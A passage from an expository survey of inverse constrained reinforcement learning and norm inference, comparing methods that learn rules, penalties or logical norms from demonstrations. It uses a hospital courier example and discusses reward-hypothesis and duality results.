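| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden squares that it found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Marked squares that were really forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. With two types, the average trajectory was also only about 3 per cent more probable. In this grid, a single blended reward worked nearly as well for finding the rules. Most of MOCI's advantage over the other methods must therefore come from something else, perhaps from learning the reward at all. Separate aims may matter more in a larger world where they conflict more, but nobody has yet shown this for MOCI.

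The user also has to choose the number of types in advance and set the threshold as carefully as in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. If the threshold is too low, MOCI closes squares that the travellers merely disliked. With 20 demonstrations, false constraints became slightly more common as the grid grew from 25 to 100 squares, because the same number of paths covered less of it.

### Different rules for different people

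A lorry needs a longer gap to the vehicle in front than a car does. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore drop the assumption that everyone obeys the same constraint. The demonstrators share a task reward, but each type has its own constraint, and the recordings don't show who belongs to which type.

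Their algorithm first trains a density model, a neural network that estimates how often each type is in a given state and takes a given action. It assigns each recorded trajectory to the type under which the whole trajectory is most probable. It then learns a constraint for each type, in much the same way as Anwar and colleagues, and trains a policy for each type to earn reward within that constraint. Each policy also receives a bonus for behaviour typical of its type, which keeps the policies distinct. The algorithm then updates the density model with new trajectories from these policies and repeats the cycle.

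Judging whole trajectories matters because a lorry and a car often behave alike for a while. Suppose each step of a journey is 1.2 times as probable for a lorry as for a car, and both types are equally common. After one step, the probability that the vehicle is a lorry is only 55 per cent, but after ten such steps it is 86 per cent.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. Each robot had two types, one that had to stay out of a region behind the start and one that had to stay out of a region in front of it. The figures measure how often the policy learned for each type broke that type's rule.

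| Robot | No sorting | Sorting by single steps | Sorting by whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 31% / 25% |

Sorting whole trajectories clearly helped, but the results for Swimmer and Walker were still far from safe and varied a lot between the three training runs. The algorithm also recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20 per cent of the expert trajectories in the first round. In a preliminary test on German motorway recordings, it distinguished between cars that stayed at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and cars that stayed at least 40 metres behind.

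It is unclear whether these robots and cars differ in their rules or their aims. A robot that always runs forwards may be barred from the region behind it, or its reward may favour going forwards. A driver who keeps 40 metres back may follow a stricter rule or be more cautious. Qiao and colleagues attribute every difference between types to constraints, while Shah and colleagues attribute every difference to preferences. If half the couriers walk through the ward and half never do, the first approach infers a rule that binds only some of them. MOCI infers no rule, because it discards any state that someone has visited as a possible constraint. Instead, it attributes a dislike of the ward to some couriers. The log is consistent with both accounts, so the answer depends on which model the researcher chooses.

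### When people break a rule for a good reason

A courier who usually stays out of the closed ward may still run through it in an emergency. Her colleagues share the rule, but none treats it as absolute. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) give the similar example of drivers who exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns a penalty and subtracts it from the nominal reward. The penalty is a weighted sum of features, and each weight determines how much one kind of violation reduces the reward. The algorithm fits these weights with a version of maximum entropy IRL for stochastic environments.

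Because the nominal reward stays fixed, the penalties are in its units. Suppose the nominal reward is minus one per minute and the couriers take the six-minute ward route on a quarter of their trips, when the corridor takes eight minutes and the basement nine. A penalty of about 2.8 minutes per pass through the ward reproduces this behaviour. If an emergency makes each minute count three times as much, the two minutes saved over the corridor are worth six ordinary ones, and a robot that uses the same penalty would take the ward route on 96 per cent of trips. This is sensible only if the couriers' penalty also stays the same in an emergency, which can't be confirmed from a log of ordinary days.

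Glazier and colleagues tested the method only on simulated travellers in grids, none of whom faced an emergency. The penalty was 4 for a straight move and 50 for a violation, so breaking a rule was worthwhile only if it saved more than 12 squares. One move in ten failed and sent the traveller in a random direction, which presumably caused many of the violations. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a fixed penalty from noisy behaviour, but not that people weigh rules against reasons in this way.

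The method rarely inferred constraints that didn't exist, even from few demonstrations. On Scobee and Sastry's own grid with hard constraints, it matched or beat their algorithm. That comparison required turning prices into probabilities, which the researchers did with the formula

P(constrained) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

where σ measures the spread of the rewards. They counted a state as forbidden when this probability reached 0.6, or a penalty of about 1.4σ. A penalty of zero still gives a probability of 27 per cent, so the numbers are more useful for ranking constraints than as literal probabilities.

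The penalties can also help a learner in a new grid. The researchers moved the coloured squares, the forbidden squares, and the start and goal, and supplied 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 such grids, a learner that began with the old penalties learned faster and ended with a higher reward than one that started from scratch. Penalties for colours and actions can carry over because they don't depend on where anything is.

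### What the demonstrations must contain

The learner can distinguish people's aims from a shared rule only if some people have a reason to break the rule. A porter whose errands never pass near the ward provides no evidence about the rule, even after a thousand trips. Other people must also use the places that are open, or those places will look closed to the learner.

Kim and colleagues worked out that, to identify a constraint completely, a learner needs as many different experts as there are pairs of a state and an action. Each expert must behave optimally and be limited by the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A building with 50 places and four directions of movement would require 200 such experts, and no hospital log would meet these conditions.

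The researchers consider exact recovery too strong a goal because a robot needs to know the rules only for places it might want to enter. They proved a weaker result, which assumes that observed and future tasks are drawn at random from the same source. With enough observed tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average over new tasks, nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts'. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so going from a thousand candidates to a million less than doubles it. But because the guarantee covers only the average, the policies can still fail seriously on rare tasks, such as the emergencies in which a rule may matter most.

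### A habit that everyone shares

Suppose the same supervisor trained all the couriers, and they walk round the chapel because she always did, although nobody has ever forbidden them to cross it. They avoid it on every delivery, so adding more tasks only strengthens the apparent evidence for a rule. Kim and colleagues describe their aim as recovering "a shared component of the demonstrator's objective", but that component could be a common habit or dislike just as easily as a rule.

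More demonstrations help if the dislike is mild. On the errand with routes of two, three and four minutes, a courier who dislikes the fastest route as much as three extra minutes of walking may well avoid it ten times in a row. If ten couriers share this dislike, the chance that all of them avoid the route on all ten trips is below 1 in 10,000. Someone will almost certainly take it, which shows that it isn't prohibited. But if they dislike the route as much as ten extra minutes of walking, the chance that anyone takes it in those hundred trips is less than 1 per cent, and the learner will almost certainly infer a prohibition.

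For a delivery robot, this mistake may add only a few minutes per trip. It is more serious for a researcher who wants to know what the couriers value, or for a hospital that wants to change the routes. A new courier with different training could expose the habit by crossing the chapel, and after one such trip MOCI would rule out the chapel as a constraint. But if she walked through the children's ward because nobody had told her it was closed, MOCI would rule out the ward as well.

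## The case for rules stated explicitly

A hospital can tell a new courier that the children's ward is closed instead of teaching her with a hundred recorded trips. Once she knows the rule, she can use it to explain a detour, or ask whether it still applies in an emergency. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that machines that act among people need rules stated explicitly. They criticise a suggestion by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that AI systems could learn ethical behaviour through IRL.

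### What a fitted reward can't explain

People judge an action by more than the movements they see. According to Arnold and colleagues, they also consider what the agent intended, its reasons, the norms that applied, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Someone in a queue can explain that she is waiting because she wants a ticket, or because that is how queues work. A robot that has only learned the behaviour can report the behaviour but can't give a reason for it.

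The same norm can also lead to different behaviour. If a patient is in pain, one visitor may call a nurse and another may hold the patient's hand. Both are following the norm of attending to someone in pain, but a learner with no concept of that norm would treat their actions as conflicting demonstrations.

A reward function assigns an act a number but doesn't identify the norm the act broke. The courier's fitted weight of −1.79 per pass through the ward could reflect a rule, a dislike or a habit. This problem is worse for a neural reward, which has no separate weight for the ward.

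A learner can also pick up bad behaviour from bad examples. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer. Buying it gains her 30. Stealing it gains her 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches her, so she does better by stealing whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. IRL applied to her behaviour would learn to steal. The researchers accept that any method that learns from observation has this problem, but think an opaque reward is harder to correct afterwards by talking to the system.

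Their most technical objection concerns time. They give an abstract example with three states, which could apply to the hospital courier. She goes from a ward to the reception desk, on to the laboratory, back to the desk and out to the ward again. At the desk, she should turn left if she came from the ward and right if she came from the laboratory. If the state records only her current location, her two visits to the desk look identical. For any reward on these states, at least one of the best policies always makes the same turn. But a courier who always turned left would go back and forth between the desk and the laboratory forever, and one who turned at random would be right only half the time.

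Recording where the courier came from would solve this, but Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that a designer who knows which part of the past to record practically knows the norm already. Recording the entire past would not work either, because she would never be in the same state twice and the learner could not generalise. The remaining option is a method that learns what to remember along with the rule.

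### Norms first, reward second

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid that stores norms as logical statements and uses reinforcement learning for everything else, because they consider it intractable to write down all of morality by hand. The agent maximises its reward using only the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. A simple norm, such as "if it is rest hour, entering the ward is forbidden", has a condition and a duty. The duty can be an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.

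In this scheme, no amount of reward can justify a violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier sets a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. The researchers illustrate this with a grid of nine squares and two goals, the nearer of which is forbidden. An ordinary learner would go to the nearer goal, but a learner with the norm goes to the other. Because the same condition can hold in many states, one norm also covers states that the agent has never visited. This matters for acts such as stabbing someone, because a robot shouldn't have to learn by trial and error that they are forbidden.

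A programmer needn't write all the norms. People could state them in ordinary language for software to translate into logic. The agent could also infer them from behaviour by fitting a logical rule instead of a reward. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) likewise favours combining stated moral principles with learning from experience, and counts safety-constrained reinforcement learning as one form of this.

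### A rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its basic parts are propositions, which are true or false at each step, such as "the courier is in the ward". Four operators add time:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

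Suppose a courier who collects samples must get a signature before she delivers them. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule is

G (collect → (¬deliver U signature))

At every step, if she collects samples, she must not deliver them until she has a signature. A program can turn any such formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and tracks what matters for the rule. Here, it tracks whether a signature is outstanding. Combining the automaton with the original MDP gives a larger MDP whose state includes this information, so ordinary planning methods work again. The formula determines what the state must record, so the designer doesn't have to guess.

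### Inferring the rule from behaviour

To learn a formula from demonstrations, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure how badly behaviour breaks a rule. Their violation cost is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting slightly less. If the rule is G ¬ward (never be in the ward) and each step lasts a minute, a two-minute short cut through the ward has a violation cost of about 2, and a ten-minute stay has one of about 10. The researchers later conceded that the seriousness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts.

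A formula gets a good score if the demonstrations break it much less than random behaviour would:

score = violation cost of the demonstrations − violation cost of random behaviour

Lower scores are better. If a random walker would spend two minutes in the ward and the courier spends none, "never enter the ward" scores about −2. "Never go on the roof" scores zero if the random walker can't get there either. The comparison also eliminates statements that are true of any behaviour. Among formulas that fit equally well, the method selects the shortest.

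Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also compares the demonstrations with what would happen without the rule, but it assumes a courier who wants to save time. Random behaviour is a much weaker comparison. A courier in a hurry will stay out of a dead-end archive because it's out of her way, while a random walker will wander in, so comparing the two gives "never enter the archive" a good score even though no such rule exists.

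There are too many formulas to check them all, so Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best formulas found so far. They ran it 20 times on each of two small problems, and each run lasted 50 generations of 100 formulas. Software agents provided the demonstrations.

In the first problem, an agent could try to reach a good state but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. The true rule was "always be in the good state". A version of the score that used only the states reached found this rule in 2 of 20 runs and returned a contradiction, which no behaviour could satisfy, in the other 18. A version that took the agent's actions into account, and so reflected its repeated attempts, found the true rule in all 20 runs.

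The second problem was a robot vacuum cleaner with a battery that needed recharging. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. No run returned this rule among its best solutions. Every run instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always clean now or later". The researchers argue that these describe the behaviour better because they are shorter and, at least in the first case, lead to the same actions. But the actions are the same only if vacuuming is the only way to clean the room. A robot that also had a mop could satisfy "the room is always clean" without vacuuming.

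The problem had only 77 states, yet the version that used actions took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that an ordinary reward could represent the behaviour in both problems, and that IRL would probably have found it faster. They suggest that a learner could ask for demonstrations in new situations instead of just watching. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) pursues the related idea of learning such rules by asking questions.

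### Weights for rules that conflict

A courier may have to deliver within ten minutes and also stay out of the ward, when the only route around it takes twelve. To resolve such conflicts, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the weighted sum of the violation costs. Their algorithm receives the list of norms and learns the weights from demonstrations. It starts with guessed weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and adjusts them until this behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

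They tested it on a grid of nine squares. The simulated agent started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms, which were to always be in the good square at the top left and never be in the bad square between the two corners. As the second norm was given more weight, the agent took longer detours, and eventually it stopped trying to reach the good square. The researchers chose one pair of weights for each kind of behaviour.

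| Demonstrated behaviour | True weights (good square / bad square) | Recovered weights | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad square | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.33 | Yes |
| Short detour through the centre | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.67 | Yes |
| Long detour along the far side | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.90 | Yes |
| Ignores the good square | 0.06 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.93 | Not in every square |

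The recovered weights differ from the true ones because a range of weights produces the same route. The algorithm also received two false norms, to avoid the good square and to stay in the bad one. It gave them almost no weight in the first three cases, but in the last it assigned a weight of 0.07 to avoiding the good square.

The weighted sum resembles a composite reward, but it weights violations of whole rules instead of features. The agent still trades one rule against another, but each weight belongs to a rule that people can read. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules, because at each step the algorithm considers every combination of rules that the agent might suspend. Ten rules give 1,024 combinations, and the researchers consider the method impractical for real systems.

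### Norm inference compared with IRL

In 2018, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared norm inference with IRL on two tasks, one where the demonstrator followed a norm and another where it maximised a reward. All the demonstrators were again software agents.

In the first task, a robot looks after a patient who occasionally gives or withdraws consent to care. The robot should give care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. Each signal has a 10 per cent chance of occurring at each step, and the state records any signal given at that step and whether the robot gave care at the previous one. A planner that knew this rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and the researchers repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the policy learned by IRL did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

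The second task was a grid of 16 squares, each with a random reward. The demonstrator maximised its total reward and followed no norm. Norm inference still found formulas that described its behaviour, and in many of the 50 trials an agent that followed them earned nearly as much as the demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | IRL | Norm inference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the consent norm | Wrong in 30–70% of steps | Not run; should find the norm "in principle" |
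| Maximises a random reward | Not run; assumed to work | Often close to the demonstrator's reward |

Neither task tested both methods, so the experiments can't show which is better. Kasenberg and colleagues expected norm inference to take a long time on the consent task because the norm is a long formula. They compare looking for norms to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. The second task supports looking for norms as a way to predict behaviour, but it also means that finding a norm is poor evidence that the demonstrator had one.

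The consent task is weaker evidence against IRL than it appears. The researchers attribute the failure to missing memory, because the patient's last signal may have come several steps earlier. But the state records the robot's previous action, so the robot can follow the norm perfectly by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating that action. A reward that depends on the state and the action can teach this, for instance by giving a point for each step that fits the pattern.

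The experiment allowed only rewards that depend on the state, with one feature for each of six states. Because the signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, giving care has the same consequences in all six. Under such a reward, the same action is therefore best in every state, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. The restriction to state-based rewards is enough to explain the result. The courier at the reception desk is a better example of missing memory, since nothing about the desk shows where she came from.

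### Switching between two policies

Another way to make rules visible is to keep rule-following and reward-seeking in separate policies and record which one is in charge. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, built such a system for the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only for a short time after Pac-Man swallows a special capsule. The researchers added the rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, but the learner had to infer it from examples. The system has three parts:

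1. IRL fits a reward to demonstrations that respect the rule, and reinforcement learning turns this reward into a cautious policy.
2. Reinforcement learning on the game's own points produces a greedy policy.
3. A selector chooses one of the two policies at every step. It learns from a payoff of λ × (fitted reward) + (1 − λ) × (game points), where both terms include what the agent can expect later. The user sets λ between 0 and 1.

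The program that produced the 100 demonstrations was trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and it made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The fitted reward gave eating a ghost a weight of −0.97, compared with −0.23 for losing the game and +0.06 for winning it.

The greedy policy averaged 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170. The cautious policy ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts. The selector's behaviour changed abruptly with λ. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22.

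At moderate values of λ, the selector learned to use the greedy policy while no ghost could be eaten, switch to the cautious one when Pac-Man swallowed a capsule, and switch back when the effect wore off. The cautious policy already averaged 93 per cent of the points available without eating ghosts, so the selector's main benefit here is letting an observer see each switch as it happens, rather than raising the score.

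The system is less explicit than the hybrid that Arnold and colleagues wanted. Its record shows which policy made a move, but not why that policy preferred it. The "rule" is a fitted reward that also includes winning and losing. People can read a ban on eating ghosts from this reward because the researchers supplied the number of ghosts eaten as a feature. They also gave the selector exactly the information it needed, the distance to the nearest edible ghost.

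*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats Noothigattu and colleagues' method as representative of work in which an agent pursues a non-moral reward within ethical constraints. Peschl's *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) replaced hand-made features with a neural network. In his simulated burning warehouse, the agent learned from ten human demonstrations to rescue lost workers while still spending time on its main task. But he trained a single policy on a weighted mixture of the two aims, so there is no switch between them to observe. He also assumed that the demonstrated norms never conflict.

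### Language models and separate cost models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In the standard version, a single reward has to reflect both how helpful and how harmful an answer is.

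Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then looks for the most helpful behaviour that keeps the cost below a threshold. This is a constrained Markov decision process with text as its states and actions. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports that Safe RLHF reduces harmful answers more than standard RLHF does, without much loss of helpfulness.

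A demonstration records what someone did, while a preference label records which of two answers someone judged better, often when a machine wrote both. The labeler doesn't have to be able to write a good answer, and the researcher chooses the question. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harm separately, so the division between reward and cost is already in the data. A hospital could ask a supervisor which of two routes is faster, and then which disturbs the children more. Someone who only watches the courier has to infer that division from her choices. The success of Safe RLHF is therefore not evidence that demonstrations can reveal the division between reward and cost.

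A cost model isn't an explicit rule either. Its score can show that an answer was rated badly for harm rather than unhelpfulness, but not which rule the answer broke.

Chua and colleagues propose learning constraints from demonstrations with an extension of IRL that fits a reward and several cost functions together. The method uses both good and bad examples, and in one of the bad ones a chatbot gives the wrong capital for France and then insults the user. Because somebody has to label the examples as good or bad, these data are also more informative than ordinary demonstrations.

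Their experiment was much simpler than the proposal. An agent had to cross a grid of 25 rooms, described in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)", without entering a danger zone. Later, a second danger zone appeared, and the learner received new demonstrations that took it into account. The researchers supplied the reward, and in the basic version the learned constraint consisted of one number for each room and direction. They compared it with a handwritten constraint and with no constraint, and repeated the test with DistilBERT, a small language model. The table shows results before and after the second danger zone appeared.

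| Agent | Constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Learned | 21% / 23% | 0.83 / 1.52 |
| Basic | None | 16% / 19% | 1.76 / 2.59 |
| Basic | Written by hand | 21% / 21% | 1.10 / 1.86 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20% / 20% | 0 / 0 |
| DistilBERT | None | 30% / 29% | 1.34 / 2.18 |
| DistilBERT | Written by hand | 90% / 90% | 0.08 / 0.04 |

For the basic agent, the differences are small compared with the variation between the ten trials. With DistilBERT, the learned constraint prevented every violation, but the agent usually failed to reach the goal. The lack of violations alone doesn't show that the constraint is useful, because an agent that hardly moves would also avoid danger. With the handwritten rule, the agent committed a few violations but succeeded 90 per cent of the time. These results support writing down a known rule more than they support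 learning one. They don't show that a system can learn a rule as a sentence, since the basic agent's constraint contained no words.

### Who supplies the vocabulary?

Before anyone can write or infer a rule about consent, the system needs a proposition for "the patient has given consent". A real robot would have to recognise consent from speech and gestures. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this but point out that IRL usually needs someone to supply features too. Neural networks could learn the propositions from raw data, but the resulting rules might no longer be readable.

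In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz treat a moral vocabulary as part of moral competence, because an agent needs one to represent norms and talk about them. On this view, any approach has to supply that vocabulary. But a vocabulary doesn't ensure good rules. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that systems which learn norms purely from people's behaviour and feedback depend on luck, since their norms can only be as ethical as their examples. He wants designers to give them some basic moral norms as guard rails. In the shop, that could be a rule against leaving without paying, whatever the other customers do.

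### The letter and the point of a rule

Arnold and Scheutz, two of the researchers behind the 2017 critique, later raised a difficulty for their own side. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, they argue that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's purpose, and that neither logic-based nor data-based methods had dealt with this problem. They propose combining common-sense reasoning with learning from data.

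Suppose the hospital closes the ward during rest hours so that the children can sleep. A courier who pushes a rattling trolley along the corridor outside obeys the rule and wakes them all. Another courier runs into the ward with a defibrillator, which breaks the rule but is obviously right. A reward based on the children's rest and their lives could score both cases correctly if someone had included noise and emergencies among its features. The written rule is easier to teach and check, but couriers can apply it well only if they also know why the hospital made it.

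## Can one reward express a constraint?

A reward with the right features could score both the rattling trolley and the defibrillator correctly, but for some rules there may be no such reward. Whether one exists depends on the rule and on what the state records, and if none does, more demonstrations can't help a learner find one.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, suggested in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between distributions over histories, where a history lists everything the agent observed and did. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if,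 and only if, they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when a lottery replaces either one with C, at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
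- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues added temporal γ-indifference to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility, so people who doubt the reward hypothesis can now say which axiom they reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must give up incomparable goals, which nobody can rank, and incommensurable ones, which have no common unit. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy and isn't indifferent between them rejects completeness. A cost budget instead conflicts with independence and continuity.

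### Three trips in ten

Suppose a short cut through the children's ward, action a, saves the courier one minute. It has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The corridor, action b, has a reward and a cost of 0. The average cost per trip may not exceed 0.3. If she takes the short cut on a fraction p of her trips, her average reward and average cost are both p, so the best she can do is p = 0.3.

If we replace the budget with a penalty λ for each pass through the ward, the short cut earns a reward of 1 − λ and the corridor earns 0, so the average reward is (1 − λ)p.

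| Price λ | Value of the short cut | Best share of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Positive | 100% |
| Exactly 1 | Zero | Any share |
| Above 1 | Negative | 0% |

No reward on these two actions makes 30 per cent the only best choice. If the researcher gives the actions rewards x and y, the average reward is px + (1 − p)y. This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless x = y, in which case every p is equally good.

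A maximum entropy reward can match the 30 per cent exactly, because that model expects people to mix their actions. The odds of the short cut are 0.3 to 0.7, so the difference between the two rewards must be

x − y = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

The courier likes the short cut and would take it every time if the hospital let her, but anyone reading this number would conclude that she mildly dislikes it. Her aims don't change with the budget, yet the same calculation gives a difference of 0 with a budget of 0.5, which looks like indifference, and +0.85 with a budget of 0.7, which looks like a liking.

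Fixing the nominal reward at 1 and learning only a reward correction doesn't solve the problem. The learned correction is −1.85, although a penalty of 1 would balance the two routes. If the researcher assumes a more consistent courier, with β = 10, the correction shrinks to −1.08. Its size therefore depends on both the budget and an assumption about how consistently the courier optimises. The model still fits the recorded trips perfectly, and the error matters only when the payoffs change.

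### The right price exists

A price can still reveal how much reward is possible within the budget. For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian:

D(λ) = the maximum over p of p − λ(p − 0.3)

No policy within the budget can earn more than D(λ), because the term after the minus sign is zero or negative for such a policy. D(λ) equals 1 − 0.7λ for λ between 0 and 1, and 0.3λ for larger λ. The lowest of these upper limits is 0.3, at λ = 1, which is also the most the courier can earn within the budget. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest upper limit and the true optimum, is therefore zero.

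Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds in general for constrained Markov decision processes, assuming bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare. Their proof mixes the best policy under a tight budget with the best under a loose one, which gives a third policy with the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. Each equal increase in the budget therefore adds no more reward than the one before, and the right penalty per unit of cost is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. For the courier, every extra pass the hospital allows saves one minute, so the penalty is one minute per pass.

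This means that a designer with a single reward can explore the same trade-offs by varying the penalty weights as by varying the constraint limits. The result nearly holds for neural networks that can represent almost any policy, though Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in common use mostly can't. They tested the theory on a simulated agent that could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved each step exactly, the gap effectively vanished and the agent learned to take the safe bridge. Always taking that bridge is close to the best policy here, so the test required hardly any randomisation.

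The zero duality gap also depends on the agent knowing its environment's transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the agent has to guard against a range of transition probabilities and the gap is not zero. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

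### Why the right price isn't enough

When the gap is zero, the penalty gives the right total reward, but an agent facing that penalty may still exceed the budget. At one minute per pass, the courier has no reason to stop at three trips in ten.

A constrained MDP cannot always be solved by adding a weighted penalty to the reward and treating the result as an ordinary MDP, even with the right weight. Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that it can "the scalarization fallacy" in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Every ordinary MDP has a best policy that never randomises, but in some constrained MDPs every such policy is worse than the best randomised one. An optimal policy for the combined reward can therefore fail to solve the constrained problem.

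He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. A hospital that can change the price is like that opponent. If the courier takes the short cut more than 30 per cent of the time, the hospital can lower her total by raising the price, and if she takes it less often, it can do so by lowering the price. At exactly 30 per cent, changing the price doesn't affect her total.

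Szepesvári also shows that the best policy under a budget can depend on where trips begin, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Suppose a short cut on trips from the left wing earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of the budget, while each trip from the right wing adds 1 unit. The courier may take the short cut on two-thirds of left-wing trips if 60 per cent of all trips start there, but on only a quarter of them if 80 per cent do.

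*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), published by the same four researchers two years after the duality proof, gives an example that needs no unusual set-up. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the areas, and from an area it can stay or return. Choosing each move by coin toss solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. No weighted sum of rewards singles out this policy. If both areas are worth less than the base, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little to spend a third in each area. If one area is worth the most, the agent stays there permanently. If all three places are worth the same, every policy is equally good.

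*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems that no fixed reward on states and actions can represent.

This limitation may matter little in practice. Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs, which Szepesvári cites, shows that a problem with n constraints always has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. With one constraint, the courier needs to choose at random at one junction at most. Ordinary learning algorithms also remain useful if the penalty weights keep changing while the policy learns. In Szepesvári's simulation, this worked when the weight adapted faster than the policy. When the policy adapted faster, as in nearly all the papers he knew of, it kept swinging between extremes. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, but that research on single rewards is still worthwhile.

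### Is a budget irrational?

Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained objective can violate both independence and continuity. The courier's budget does too.

The hospital prefers "never take the short cut" to "always take it", because always taking it breaks the budget. If a lottery sends her down the corridor on 80 per cent of trips and she follows one of these policies on the rest, then under "always" she takes the short cut on only 20 per cent of trips. That is within the budget and saves 0.2 minutes per trip on average, while "never" saves no time. The hospital now prefers "always", which violates the independence axiom.

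The hospital prefers a policy that takes the short cut on 30 per cent of trips to one that takes it on 10 per cent, and prefers both to one that always takes it. Continuity requires some mixture of the 30 and 100 per cent policies to be exactly as good as the 10 per cent policy. No such mixture exists, because the 30 per cent policy alone is better than the 10 per cent policy, and mixing in even a little of the 100 per cent policy breaks the budget and makes the result worse than the 10 per cent policy.

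Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives fall outside their notion of goals and purposes. A hospital manager could answer that the reversal is sensible, because one more pass is harmful only when the ward isn't usually quiet. This answer is persuasive if the manager cares about how many passes actually happen, but a rule about that number is different from a limit on the expected number, and it fits the axioms better.

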